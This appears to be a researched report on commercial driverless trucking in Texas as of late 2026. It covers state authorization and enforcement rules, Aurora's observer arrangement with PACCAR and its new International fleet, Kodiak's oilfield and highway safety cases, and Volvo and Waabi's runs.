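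TxDMV has since set up an advisory committee on automated vehicles, according to its *Adoption of Revision to Subchapter D. Advisory Committees* (2026). The committee can recommend changes, but the legislature would have to act before the department could demand information that the statute does not let it demand.

### How the state can stop a truck

Because TxDMV reviews so little beforehand, its powers after something goes wrong matter a great deal. It can suspend an authorization immediately if the holder fails to update its documents. Holders normally have 30 days after a material change to do so, or five days if the department asks for a document. The department must promptly lift the suspension once the company sends the missing documents.

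Stopping an unsafe truck takes longer, because TxDMV must first determine that the vehicle is not in safe operating condition and that its operation has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury. TxDMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026) lists death, serious permanent disfigurement and the prolonged loss of a bodily function among these injuries. TuSimple's crash near Tucson injured nobody, so TxDMV could act on a similar crash only if it found that the truck was likely to seriously injure someone.

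The process then runs as follows:

1. TxDMV sends the company a notice with its evidence and a "reasonable period" to fix the problem.
2. The company fixes it and certifies how, which ends the matter. If it doesn't, TxDMV issues a decision to suspend, revoke, cancel or restrict the authorization.
3. The company has 10 days to request a review, and TxDMV has another 10 days to complete one. The penalty takes effect only when the decision becomes final.
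4. The company then has 10 days to ask for a hearing before the State Office of Administrative Hearings. If the hearing does not happen within 60 days of the final decision, the company automatically gets its authorization back.

The truck can keep its authorization during the correction period and for up to 20 days after the decision. Police can still enforce traffic law at the roadside during that time. Dallas asked for a way to suspend companies quickly when safety was at stake. TxDMV replied that it could demand updated documents within five days, but a company with a dangerous truck and up-to-date paperwork would pass that check.

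The act may also be a poor fit for software faults. TxDMV reads its enforcement powers as applying to individual vehicles, not to a whole fleet. A worn brake may affect only one truck, but a bad software update could affect every truck a company runs.

### Whether an observer counts as a human driver

The authorization requirement applies only to operation "without a human driver", which raises the question of whether an observer in the driver's seat, as Aurora had, counts as one. The Texas Legislature defined a human driver as a person in the vehicle "who controls all or part of the dynamic driving task". That task includes monitoring the road and responding to events as well as steering and braking.

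A safety driver fits this definition fairly well because the job is to monitor and respond, but an observer has no such duty and does not seem to fit it. On this reading, a truck with an observer behind the wheel is operating without a human driver, so the company needs authorization to haul freight with it.

The wording is open to dispute, though, because an observer may well be watching the road, which is part of the driving task. But the definition requires control, and someone who watches without being expected to act has no control until they take the wheel.

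A very literal reading has the opposite problem, because it would require authorization even for a truck with a safety driver. The act describes the system as performing the *entire* driving task, which would leave nothing for a human to control. That reading is hard to reconcile with another provision, which allows the system to operate "regardless of whether a human driver" is present. The legislature evidently thought that a human driver could be aboard while the system was driving.

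Under the statute, an observer is probably not a human driver, but the text does not settle the question. TxDMV has addressed only a related case, telling Austin that a remote operator is not a human driver because that person is not in the vehicle. When the city asked whether companies needed authorization for testing and mapping, the department replied that "the answer depends on the facts". Its handout for police adds to the confusion by describing the operator as whoever causes the system to engage, whereas under the statute the operator is the system itself.

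A careful company can avoid the problem by getting authorization anyway, since it is free. A company's authorization therefore doesn't show that its cabs are empty. The requirement covers commercial transport of goods or passengers, so a test run with an empty cab and an empty trailer may not need authorization.

### Who has authorization

TxDMV began taking applications in spring 2026 and announced its authorization system on April 21 in *Texas Rolls Out Authorization System for Commercial Automated Motor Vehicles* (2026). When the requirements became enforceable on May 28, the agency's public register showed four companies with trucks, according to *Waymo dominates autonomous vehicle registrations as Tesla trails behind* (2026).

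| Company | Trucks on the register, May 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Aurora | 91 |
| Gatik | 64, mostly medium-size |
| Kodiak | 33 |
| Waabi | 13 |

These 201 trucks may not all have been in use, and the figures don't show how many ran without a safety driver. More companies have prepared for driverless operation than the table suggests. The Texas Department of Public Safety's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also lists responder plans from Bot Auto, PlusAI, Stack and Torc, although filing a plan does not by itself authorize a company to operate. CDLLife's *Texas launches system for public complaints about driverless commercial vehicles* names Bot Auto, along with Aurora, Gatik and Kodiak, as running commercial freight routes in the state.

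There is little enforcement to report. TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026), a June 2 news release, announced a public complaint process but no action against any company. The state publishes complaints only after closing them. As of September 1, it had published none against the robotaxi company Waymo, which then had 736 vehicles on the register, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Texas registry*. Waymo may still have complaints under investigation, and its record is very weak evidence about trucks.

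## Aurora in Texas: a driverless launch, an observer's return and a new truck

Aurora had more trucks on the Texas register in May 2026 than any other company. By then it had been running a service it called driverless for a year, but a person had sat in the driver's seat for nearly all of that time. PACCAR, the parent company of Peterbilt and Kenworth, had built the trucks and asked for someone to be there. Texas law did not require it, and Aurora said the person was not needed for safety.

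### Four years of freight with safety drivers

Aurora, a Pittsburgh company, develops the Aurora Driver, an automated driving system for trucks and cars. From 2021 it hauled customers' freight in Texas with safety drivers at the wheel. By its own count, it delivered more than 10,000 loads over three million miles this way before launching its driverless service in 2025. These trips gave Aurora practice on the Dallas–Houston route, where it planned to remove the driver first.

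In its third-quarter 2022 results, Aurora (2022) said it would launch its trucking service by the end of 2024. A year later, Aurora (2023) was still working to close its safety case, ready its hardware and improve the system's performance on commercial runs. In October 2024 the company moved the launch to April 2025, which it called "modestly later" than intended, according to ABC News' *Autonomous truck company Aurora delays hauling freight without human drivers until April* (2024).

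In the results it released with the new date, Aurora (2024) reported that customers had already contracted for all the capacity it expected to have at launch, so a lack of demand does not explain the delay. Since the company also had a public deadline to meet, the delay is mild evidence that its internal safety process could hold up a launch.

### What the safety case had to show

Aurora would remove the safety driver once it had "closed" its safety case, which means that it judged every claim in the argument to have enough evidence behind it for the planned route and conditions. The framework it published in 2021 starts from the claim that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support that one:

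1. The vehicle is acceptably safe when everything is working ("proficient").
2. It is acceptably safe when something breaks ("fail-safe").
3. The company finds and resolves safety problems that pose an unreasonable risk ("continuously improving").
4. The vehicle copes with foreseeable misuse and with events it cannot avoid ("resilient").
5. The company itself is fit to run such vehicles ("trustworthy").

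Engineers break each claim into narrower ones until they reach claims they can check. For example, the second claim might lead to the claim that a backup computer takes over quickly enough when the main one fails. Engineers could test that by cutting power to the main computer and timing the handover.

Chris Urmson, Aurora's chief executive and co-founder, reported in *Updating Our Driverless Operations* (2025) that the testing and analysis behind the launch involved nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests, an average of about 270 tests per requirement. Computers must have run most of these tests, because a team doing one a minute around the clock would need more than five years to finish.

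The totals are hard to interpret because Aurora set the requirements and decided what counted as a pass. They also don't show whether the list of requirements was complete. Uber had not designed the software it used in Tempe to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and millions of tests against a list with the same gap would not have exposed the problem. Supervised driving on real roads can expose such gaps because the truck encounters situations that nobody planned for.

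Aurora says that Edge Case, a safety consultancy, reviewed its safety case and found it well organized, up to date and in line with the industry's best practices (Lockridge, 2026, *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*). This finding is about how Aurora builds and maintains its argument, and is not an independent judgment that the trucks are safe. In July 2026, more than a year after the launch, Lockridge described the review as recent.

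A closed safety case covers only the conditions the company has validated. Aurora's first driverless service ran during the day, and Aurora (2025) announced the start of night driving that July. Validation for rain and heavy wind took longer. In the fall of 2025, the company expected to finish it with its January 2026 software, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso* (2025).

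### Nineteen days with an empty driver's seat

Aurora made its first driverless commercial round trip on April 27, 2025. The truck took a trailer from Dallas to Houston and brought back a load of pastries. In *Aurora Delivers*, Urmson (2025) describes riding in the back seat at 65 mph, chatting with colleagues and watching YouTube. He notes that the truck had no police escort and that the road wasn't closed. Otto and TuSimple had both used police escorts for their best-known runs.

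Aurora announced the service on May 1, with Uber Freight and Hirschbach Motor Lines as its first customers. Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver's Seat* (2025) reported that the service used two driverless trucks, but Aurora told investors in its *AUR Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) that it had started with one. An observer rode in the back on some trips.

On May 16, Urmson announced that the observer would move to the driver's seat. He wrote that PACCAR had requested this "because of certain prototype parts in their base vehicle platform". Aurora's trucks had covered more than 6,000 driverless miles by then. Urmson said Aurora was confident it could operate safely without someone in that seat, but had agreed out of respect for a long-time partner.

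Two days before the announcement, Bleecker Street Research had published a report claiming that Aurora did not yet have PACCAR's permission to commercialize its trucks with autonomous driving, and that PACCAR thought the technology needed more time. Bleecker Street is a short seller, a firm that profits when a company's share price falls, so it had an interest in making any disagreement look serious. Aurora declined to comment on the report. PACCAR's request makes the second claim more believable, but does not show that Aurora launched without permission.

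### What PACCAR said

PACCAR did not publicly explain its reasons when Aurora made the change. It declined to comment to Trucking Dive, a trade news site, and did not respond to Insurance Journal's questions. The explanation about prototype parts therefore comes from Aurora, which did not identify the parts.

Aurora's explanations are also hard to reconcile. Lockridge later recalled that the company told Heavy Duty Trucking in 2025 that the change was not due to any safety or technical problem. Yet an unproven part sounds like a technical concern. Perhaps Aurora meant that the parts had not malfunctioned, which could be true even if PACCAR had not finished testing them. TechYes' *Aurora driverless truck triple routes texas* (2026), a repost of a press report, includes a third explanation from Urmson, who said Aurora went along with such requests as a matter of optics.

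*PCAR (2025 - Q2)*, a machine-written summary of PACCAR's July 2025 earnings call, reports that the company's autonomous trucks were running with drivers "for safety and validation purposes". It adds that management gave no date for driverless production and was concentrating on fully validated systems. A year later, chief executive Preston Feight told analysts that PACCAR had "no plans to take the driver out at this point in time", as quoted in Transport Topics' *Paccar leaves drivers in autonomous trucks for now* (2026).

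Feight called the person a driver, but Aurora calls its employee an observer. He may have been using the word loosely, since he was answering a general question about PACCAR's autonomous trucks, and PACCAR also works with the developers Kodiak and Stack. Still, neither of PACCAR's statements suggests that the person is there only for appearances.

### Could the observer take over?

Insurance Journal reported that the person in the driver's seat would "be able to intervene if needed". Urmson wrote that the observer "will not operate the vehicle" and that the Aurora Driver would remain responsible for all the driving, including pulling over. An Aurora spokesperson told Trucking Dive that observers were there to help get the truck moving again after it stopped on the shoulder, for example because of a blown tire or weather the company had not yet validated its system for. Observers had no part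 in deciding whether the truck should stop.

Both accounts could be accurate. An observer in the driver's seat can grab the wheel, but Aurora did not make it the observer's job to watch for reasons to do so.

Aurora's account doesn't explain why the person had to change seats, though. Someone whose work starts after the truck has stopped can ride in the back and climb forward when needed. The company's spokesperson similarly told Heavy Duty Trucking that observers "could be in any seat". Sitting in front mainly changes what a person can do while the truck is moving. Since PACCAR specifically asked for someone in the driver's seat, it probably wanted a person within reach of the controls, or wanted to be able to say there was one.

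An observer would be an unreliable backup in a sudden emergency. Uber's operator in Tempe looked up about a second before the crash and braked only after it, even though supervising the car was her job. Someone who has been told the driving is not their responsibility has less reason to watch the road and may hesitate before touching the wheel. The observer could be more useful if a problem developed slowly, with signs such as a strange vibration or a burning smell.

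### Backup brakes, steering and power

A few parts might matter so much to PACCAR partly because of what a driver can do when a truck's electronics fail.

| System | With a driver at the wheel | With an empty cab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brakes | The pedal can usually still send air to the brakes if the electronic controls fail | A second controller must be able to apply the brakes |
| Steering | The driver can turn the wheel, though with much more effort if power assistance is lost | A second motor or actuator must be able to turn the wheels |
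| Power | The driver can still use the pedal and steering wheel | A separate supply must keep the backup computer, brakes and steering running |

Ordinary heavy trucks already have some protection against losing air pressure in their brakes. The brakes run on compressed air in two separate circuits, and springs apply the parking brakes automatically if the pressure falls too far. This will stop a truck with a serious air leak, even if nobody is aboard. But the truck may stop in a traffic lane, because the springs can't steer it to the shoulder.

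A steering failure leaves the least time to respond. A truck 8.5 feet wide, centered in a 12-foot lane, has 1.75 feet on each side. At 65 mph, a truck pointed one degree off course drifts sideways at about 1.7 feet per second, so it reaches the line in about a second and is more than three feet into the next lane after three seconds. A backup steering system has to take over almost immediately, and even an alert person might be too slow.

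The other backups depend on power. Two steering motors are of little use if both run off the same battery cable and it breaks. Engineers therefore try to separate the two power supplies so that a short circuit in one does not disable the other. The truck must also check its backups regularly, because one could fail unnoticed before it is needed.

A hypothetical example shows how much a shared weakness can matter. Suppose a truck has two steering systems, each of which fails once every 10,000 hours. After losing one, the truck needs a minute to pull over. If the failures are independent, the truck will lose both systems within that minute about once every 3 billion hours. But if one failure in 100 disables both systems at once, it will lose all steering about once every 500,000 hours. In a fleet of 200 trucks, each driving 3,000 hours a year, that would happen about once a year.

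A prototype part may work well, but one reason to be wary of it is that a manufacturer that has built only a few has little evidence of how often it fails, or whether one defect could affect both the main system and its backup. Simulated driving can't provide that evidence, because it doesn't expose a connector to years of heat and vibration. Urmson did not say whether PACCAR's prototype parts belonged to the brakes, steering or power supply, so this may not be the correct explanation.

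### Why PACCAR and Aurora might disagree

PACCAR makes its money from conventional trucks, and Aurora's handful of driverless ones added almost nothing to its sales. If one of them killed someone, PACCAR could face lawsuits and damage to the Peterbilt name. PACCAR gave up very little by asking for a person in the seat. Aurora, however, needed to show customers and investors that it could run its trucks without one.

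Aurora also knew far more than PACCAR about the software, but PACCAR was better placed to know how its own parts had performed in testing. Truck makers usually put parts through long durability programs before selling them in large numbers. PACCAR may have been unwilling to let a truck with unfinished parts run on public highways without someone at the controls, however good Aurora's software was.

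Aurora also has a reasonable case. If the backups work, a person who grabs the wheel unnecessarily could cause a crash that the system would have avoided. A safety driver trains to decide when to take over, and that decision is part of the job. Aurora's observer could reach the controls but was not responsible for the driving, which seems an awkward compromise if PACCAR was worried about sudden mechanical failures.

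Atlas Energy Solutions runs PACCAR's Peterbilt trucks with Kodiak's system and nobody aboard on private roads in the Permian Basin, an oil region of Texas and New Mexico, according to Transport Topics. This suggests that PACCAR was concerned about public highways or the particular parts in Aurora's trucks, though the evidence is weaker if PACCAR has little control over how Atlas uses the trucks.

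### A truck from another manufacturer

Aurora's solution was to buy different trucks. In October 2025, it told investors that it would launch a new fleet in the second quarter of 2026 to run "without a partner requested observer" (*AUR Q3 2025 Earnings Call*, 2025). It had bought LT Series tractors from International Motors for this purpose, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025). Aurora launched them on July 22, 2026, about three weeks after the second quarter ended.

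Roush Industries, an engineering and manufacturing company, refits the tractors at a facility dedicated to Aurora, installing the redundant systems and Aurora's sensors and computers. Before the launch, Aurora completed its safety case for both the new truck and the new hardware, according to Trucks, Parts, Service's *Aurora scales driverless operations with new International LT Series trucks*. The safety case had to cover both because software that was safe in a Peterbilt might not be safe in a truck with different brakes and steering.

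Aurora designed the new hardware to last a million miles and to cost about half as much as the old. The improved sensors can detect objects up to a kilometer away, a company spokeswoman said in Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026). Trucking Dive reported that Aurora told shareholders its technology gives the truck more than 34 seconds of reaction time at highway speed. That is how long a truck takes to travel a kilometer at 65 mph. The extra warning helps with a stopped vehicle far ahead on a clear road, but not with a car that swerves in front of the truck or with a failed steering motor.

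### Who is responsible for the new trucks

The refit gives Aurora much more control over the decision to remove the observer, and more responsibility for the result. Aurora owns and operates the trucks in its current service. It also holds the operating authority and carries the insurance, according to *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN. In the Peterbilt service, PACCAR was the truck's manufacturer and a development partner whose goodwill Aurora needed. With the International trucks, Aurora chose the base vehicle, hired the company that altered it and judged whether the altered truck was safe enough.

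This doesn't make Aurora liable for everything that could go wrong. International could still be responsible for a defect in the original tractor, and Roush for a badly installed part. After a crash, investigators might have to work out whether the fault lay in the original truck, the refit or the software.

An Aurora spokesperson told Lockridge that the new trucks carry freight only for customers that have approved driverless operations, including Hirschbach, Uber Freight, Detmar and the distributor McLane.

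Aurora plans to change the arrangement in 2027, when customers will be able to buy trucks and subscribe to the driving system. Hirschbach has signed a memorandum of understanding to buy 500. Trucking companies will then own and manage the vehicles, so they and their insurers may have their own views about whether anyone should be aboard.

### The person in the back seat

A roadside assistance specialist sometimes rides in the back of an International truck's cab on longer routes, a spokeswoman told Transport Topics. She said these employees were not observers and were not there to handle the truck or monitor its performance. According to Lockridge, Aurora's own blog post said that besides helping with breakdowns they might also gather feedback, but were "not there to drive or to supervise the driving".

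This is close to what Aurora was doing in April 2025, when an observer rode in the back on some trips. The main differences are the job title and the truck. In both cases the driver's seat was empty, and anyone aboard would have struggled to reach the controls in time to prevent a crash.

A specialist in the cab can deal with a blown tire much sooner than someone who has to drive there. If nobody is aboard, the truck is designed to pull over somewhere safe and continue when it can, and Aurora sends an employee if the truck needs hands-on help. That help could take a long time to arrive, since Aurora's network includes a 600-mile route across west Texas from Fort Worth to El Paso. In July 2026 the company was also arranging for outside breakdown services to support its trucks, and it expected that support to begin later in the year.

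### PACCAR after the launch

On July 28, six days after Aurora launched the International trucks, Feight made his remark about keeping the driver. The new service had therefore not changed PACCAR's public position. The next day, Aurora said it would phase out its first-generation hardware, which it had installed on Peterbilts, Trucking Dive reported.

The two companies are still working together. Urmson told analysts that they were "jointly defining the path" to putting Aurora's third-generation hardware on PACCAR's assembly lines, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). It would go into what he called PACCAR's "future autonomy-enabled platform". Aumovio, a German supplier, is due to begin making the hardware in the second half of 2027. The hardware will include a redundant fallback system, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Self-driving developers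 set target date for scalable autonomous trucking on U.S. highways*.

If PACCAR's objection really was to prototype parts, a truck with production parts from its own factory should resolve it. Feight did not say what would persuade him to remove the driver, or when he might do so. Volvo, Aurora's other manufacturing partner, plans to begin driverless operations in early 2027.

### How large the service has become

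Aurora grew slowly while the observer was in the front seat, and is now trying to expand much faster.

| Date | Trucks in Aurora's service | Total driverless miles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | One or two | More than 6,000 by May 16 |
| July 2025 | Three | More than 20,000 by the end of June |
| End of 2025 | 10 planned | |
| July 2026 | 25, including a handful of Internationals | Nearly 440,000 by the end of June |
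| End of September 2026 | 20 to 25 Internationals planned | |
| End of 2026 | About 200 planned | |

Aurora (2026) reported nearly 440,000 driverless miles when it launched the new International trucks. Almost all of those miles must have been driven with an observer in the driver's seat, because the company had driven only about 6,000 before the observer moved there and was only then launching the Internationals. This matters to anyone using the total as evidence about safety.

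The 25 trucks operating in July were also far fewer than the 91 on the state register in May, so the register evidently included many trucks that were not yet in the service or had other uses.

Aurora would need to add 13 or 14 International trucks a week to go from about 25 at the end of September to 200 by the end of December. Roush was preparing to deliver 20 a week, or about 1,000 a year. Aurora's executives said in July that deliveries would reach this rate in October, according to Trucking Dive, while a spokeswoman told Transport Topics that they would reach it by the end of the year. The target of 200 looks achievable if deliveries reach that rate in October, but difficult if they take until the end of the year.

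The network has also grown. In February 2026 Aurora said it would triple its driverless routes to 10, after validating the run from Fort Worth to Phoenix, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix* (2026). It appears to count each direction separately, since its July list has only five pairs of cities: Dallas–Houston, Dallas–Laredo, Fort Worth–El Paso, El Paso–Phoenix and Fort Worth–Phoenix. The International trucks started on Dallas–Houston, and Aurora plans to use them on the other routes. Aurora has also signed up Charger Logistics, which will begin on the route to Laredo.

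Longer routes make it more expensive to keep someone in the driver's seat. Fort Worth to Phoenix is about 1,000 miles, or more than 15 hours at 65 mph, and federal rules limit a truck driver to 11 hours of driving in a shift. A safety driver would have to stop for the night or share the trip with a second driver.

Aurora's revenue plans imply heavy use of its trucks. It expects a fleet of about 200 to bring in revenue at a rate of $80 million a year, or $400,000 per truck. CFi.CN reported that the company aims to charge more than $2 a mile for its current service. At $2, each truck would have to cover 200,000 paid miles a year, which would take nearly 3,100 hours at 65 mph. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so the fleet would need at least 300 people to fill the driver's seats.

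Aurora's revenue still covers very little of its costs. The company lost $816 million in 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 it lost $270 million, up from $201 million a year earlier, on revenue of $2 million. It spent $211 million on research and development that quarter. At the end of June it had nearly $1.2 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough for a little over five more quarters if it keeps using $225 million a quarter, as it did in the second.

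In July, Aurora expected revenue of $14 million to $16 million for 2026, including $8 million in the fourth quarter. That left $3 million to $5 million for the third. On October 8, FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reported that the company expected 2027 revenue to be 150% above its late-2026 level.

Aurora still uses safety drivers when it takes its trucks somewhere new. In May 2025, while its Dallas–Houston service was starting, it was running supervised trips between Fort Worth and Phoenix with the trucking company Werner Enterprises. In August 2026, Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits to test heavy autonomous trucks in California (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). California law requires them to start with a safety driver.

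## Kodiak and other operators: different ways of emptying the cab

Kodiak first ran trucks with nobody aboard in oilfields, on slow private roads. In early December 2026, it still had people aboard its highway trucks. The company, formerly Kodiak Robotics and now Kodiak AI, fits its driving system to other manufacturers' trucks, and some of its customers own the trucks that use it.

### Sand trucks with nobody aboard

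On May 2, 2024, a Kodiak truck with an empty cab delivered frac sand for Atlas Energy Solutions, which hauls sand in the Permian Basin. Drillers pump frac sand into wells to hold cracks in the rock open. The truck covered 21 miles of private lease roads in two hours and seven minutes, with a top speed of 15 mph, according to CCJ's *Kodiak Robotics makes first driverless haul on Texas oilfield*.

Don Burnette, Kodiak's founder and chief executive, told FleetOwner that the company had used its regular on-highway trucks for Atlas. Trucks that carried a safety driver on the interstate could run without one on Atlas's roads, which suggests that the driver's presence depended more on the road than on the truck.

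Kodiak began regular driverless work for Atlas in December 2024. By late January, the trucks had hauled 100 loads, and Atlas owned two of the trucks, according to FleetOwner's *Kodiak goes commercial* (2025). Kodiak opened an 18,000-square-foot facility in Odessa, Texas, to support the operation, Trucking Dive reported. The fleet grew to 20 trucks by the end of 2025 and 37 by the end of September 2026. By then it had done about 58,000 hours of paid driverless work, according to CFi.CN's *Kodiak安全报告更新 2026推IKEA无人高速货运* (2026).

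### Why the private roads are easier

Heavy Duty Trucking reported that Atlas's chief supply chain officer, Chris Scholla, called the lease roads "an ideal environment" for introducing autonomous trucks and said traffic on them averages under 20 mph. The table compares a truck at the top speed of Kodiak's first run with one at 65 mph. The distances are scaled from Utah's figures for a loaded tractor-trailer, and the last row assumes the truck is pointed one degree off course with 1.75 feet of room beside it.

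| | Lease road, 15 mph | Interstate, 65 mph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance covered in three seconds | 66 feet | 286 feet |
| Distance needed to stop, including reaction | About 41 feet | 525 feet |
| Time to drift out of the lane after a steering fault | About 4.6 seconds | About 1 second |

Utah's figures assume ideal conditions, and a desert road may offer less grip than dry pavement. But even if the braking distance doubled, the truck on the lease road would stop in about 65 feet. In a crash, it would also have about one-nineteenth of the energy it would have at 65 mph.

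The slower traffic also makes a stopped truck less dangerous. A loaded truck coming up behind at 20 mph needs about 65 feet to stop. Stopping in the lane may therefore be an acceptable fallback on many lease roads, although it could hold up other sand deliveries. On an interstate, the autonomous truck needs enough working steering and braking to reach the shoulder, which isn't always free.

On the private roads, dust storms reduce visibility and the heat is hard on equipment. An interstate is easier in some ways, because a median separates opposing traffic and vehicles join only at ramps. But an error at 65 mph leaves much less time to recover, and it can also endanger drivers who have nothing to do with the freight operation.

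Kodiak kept people in its highway trucks because it had not finished its own safety case. Texas law did not require a person in the cab on public highways, and Kodiak was on the state's register by May 2026. Legal access did differ on private roads, where owners and leaseholders control who uses them, so Atlas and Kodiak could agree on where the trucks would run.

The cargo is not the deciding factor either. Detmar, an Aurora customer, hauls sand in the same region. Aurora said its work for Detmar would be the first autonomous sand hauling on public roads and highways in the Permian, according to JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine.

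Kodiak says its highway safety case builds on the one it completed for the Permian. Some of that experience should carry over, because thousands of hours in the desert heat are a good test of the hardware, and Kodiak has learned to inspect, dispatch and recover trucks without relying on a person in the cab. But those hours provide little evidence about how well the trucks merge at highway speed or detect a stopped car a quarter of a mile ahead.

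### Highway trucks with someone still aboard

Kodiak has hauled freight between Dallas and Houston with safety drivers since 2019. Kodiak says its trucks have driven more than 3.5 million autonomous miles on that route (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks*, 2026). In August 2026, it began daily preparation runs with the hardware and software it plans to use without a driver. It also tests trucks with no driver on closed tracks, where it can stage situations too dangerous or too rare to try in traffic.

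In late September, these trucks still carried what Heavy Duty Trucking called a "safety observer". Kodiak said they were making delivery runs between Houston and its hub in Lancaster, south of Dallas, with no takeovers by the observer, even on the local roads where each trip starts and finishes.

The title "observer" is confusing because Aurora's observer had no responsibility for the driving, while Kodiak's statement implies that its observer could take over, which is closer to a safety driver's job. CFi.CN reported that Kodiak also hauls freight for J.B. Hunt, Martin Brower and Werner Enterprises, and described the people in those trucks as safety drivers.

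Runs without a takeover are encouraging, but Kodiak did not say how many there had been. Some of the hardest questions also have to be answered on a test track. For example, a trip on which the steering works normally provides no evidence about whether the backup steering would take over in time.

Kodiak's first highway trucks with empty cabs are meant to carry goods for IKEA, which has been testing autonomous trucks for four years, according to *Ikea to debut autonomous middle-mile delivery* (Berthiaume, 2026). *Kodiak AI Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Wallace, 2026) reported that Kodiak plans to run five trucks a day on a 219-mile section of Interstate 45. That section is part of a longer route between IKEA's distribution center in Baytown, near Houston, and its store in Frisco, north of Dallas. Human drivers will presumably cover the rest of the route.

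At 65 mph, 219 miles takes about three hours and 20 minutes, so one person could drive there and back within the federal 11-hour driving limit. Kodiak would save that person's wages, but it would gain more on a route that makes a lone driver stop overnight. The case for starting here is that Kodiak has driven the road for seven years.

Other customers are trying the system with a person aboard. *Kodiak AI and Charger USA launch autonomous trucking between Dallas and Laredo* (Guthrie, 2026) reported the start of a route that Aurora also plans to run for Charger. Werner has also worked with both developers. These freight companies seem to be comparing suppliers before they commit to one.

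### What Kodiak's percentage counts

Kodiak reports its progress toward an empty cab as a percentage called the Autonomy Readiness Measure, which is the share of "claims and evidence" in the safety case that are "materially complete". It keeps a separate safety case for each setting. Kodiak AI's *Best of 2025* put the measure at 100% for industrial work such as the Atlas operation and at 78% for long-haul trucking. The long-haul figure later rose.

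| Date | Long-haul safety case complete |
| --- | --- |
| November 2025 | 78% |
| February 2026 | 84% |
| April 2026 | 86% |
| End of July 2026 | 91% |
| End of August 2026 | 93% |
| End of October 2026 | 99% |

Kodiak AI (2026) announced the 93% figure on September 8 and said it expected to finish the safety case and launch before the end of the year. Burnette said the company knew "exactly what stands between us and driver-out long-haul operations". The remaining work was mainly final engineering checks.

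The percentage measures how much of the work is finished, not how safe the truck is. A figure of 93% doesn't mean the truck is 93% as safe as a human driver or has a 7% chance of crashing. The truck also isn't necessarily safer than it was at 91%, because the company may only have documented something that was already true.

Even one missing item can leave the main claim of a safety case without support. If 990 of 1,000 items are complete, the score is 99% whether the last 10 are all reports that need a signature or include the test showing that backup steering works.

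In November, Burnette said the remaining work included safety assessments, simulation validation, documentation and verification of the primary and backup controls, according to Wallace. The controls are especially important because an empty cab has nobody to use the pedal or steering wheel if the electronics fail.

The pace is also hard to interpret. The measure rose 15 points in the nine months to the end of August, then six points in the next two months. Many tests may have been due to finish at about the same time. Kodiak also decides for itself what counts as "materially complete", and may have judged generously. When it announced the 93% figure, it didn't give the number of claims or explain whether important ones count for more.

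A careful company's score should sometimes fall. If Kodiak had finished 990 of 1,000 items and then discovered a hazard that required 10 new ones, its score would drop from 99% to about 98%, even though the discovery improved the safety case. The published figures have only risen, perhaps because the original list was thorough or because newly finished work outweighed any additions.

Kodiak AI's *Prospectus Supplement No. 5* (2026), a securities filing, lists "real or perceived inaccuracies" in the assumptions behind "certain metrics" among the company's business risks, but does not name the readiness measure there. Public companies routinely include such warnings, so this one is not a sign of a particular problem.

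CFi.CN reported that Kodiak uses probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely different failures are and how much harm they would cause. It also uses a simulation tool called BreakPoint to search for dangerous situations. The estimated rate of serious failures, with the assumptions behind it, would be more useful to an outsider than a count of completed claims because it would allow a comparison with human drivers.

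Kodiak has one outside score, from Nauto, a company that sells driver-monitoring cameras to fleets. Nauto gave the system 98 out of 100 in October 2025, tied for the highest score it had recorded, according to Kodiak AI. Nauto had examined more than 1,000 commercial fleets. The score is good evidence that the trucks drive smoothly and carefully in ordinary traffic, but it is probably weak evidence of what they would do after losing power to the brakes.

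### Still waiting in December

Kodiak had not announced a driverless highway launch by early December 2026. On December 1, *Inside Kodiak AI's push toward driverless long-haul freight* (Fisher, 2026) described the company as nearing its debut. The next day, CFi.CN reported that Kodiak was still preparing to start the IKEA service before the end of the year, but would not launch it until the safety case was 100% complete.

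Kodiak had just published a voluntary safety self-assessment, a document that federal regulators encourage developers to produce but do not approve. It was the company's first update since 2020, when it had 10 trucks, all with safety drivers.

Kodiak's target date for running highway trucks with no one aboard has slipped slightly. In 2024, FleetOwner described the target as "mid-decade". By the end of 2025, the company was aiming for the second half of 2026. Missing the end of 2026 by a few weeks would be a poor reason to doubt the technology, and might show that the safety case was working as intended.

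Kodiak is under financial pressure to launch on time. It had $114 million in cash and securities at the end of September and expected to use $42 million to $44 million in the fourth quarter, according to Wallace. That would leave about $71 million, enough for less than five months at the same rate unless it raised more money. It has also signed a binding agreement to put its system in 75 long-haul trucks that another customer, DTL Transport, will own. This pressure doesn't show that Kodiak would launch too early, but it is a reason to have someone outside the company check the last few claims.

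The choice of truck could also matter. Roush refits Kodiak's trucks after they leave the factory, as it does Aurora's new tractors. Kodiak plans to add the International LT, but doesn't expect to run it unsupervised until the second half of 2027. Its existing trucks include PACCAR models and Daimler's Western Star. If the IKEA service uses PACCAR tractors, they will run on a public highway with empty cabs, although PACCAR has said it has no plans to remove the driver.

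### Volvo and Waabi

Volvo Autonomous Solutions, a unit of the truck maker Volvo Group, uses trucks that leave the factory ready for an automated system. It plans to begin driverless operations with its VNL Autonomous tractor in the first quarter of 2027, according to Transport Topics.

In October 2026, Volvo and the developer Waabi began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston for the logistics company Warp, according to WBAP's *Volvo, Waabi Launch Autonomous Freight Runs From Dallas To Houston* (2026). Volvo's driverless operations are not due until 2027, so these trucks presumably carry safety drivers. Waabi was already on the Texas register in May, so state authorization doesn't seem to be holding it back.

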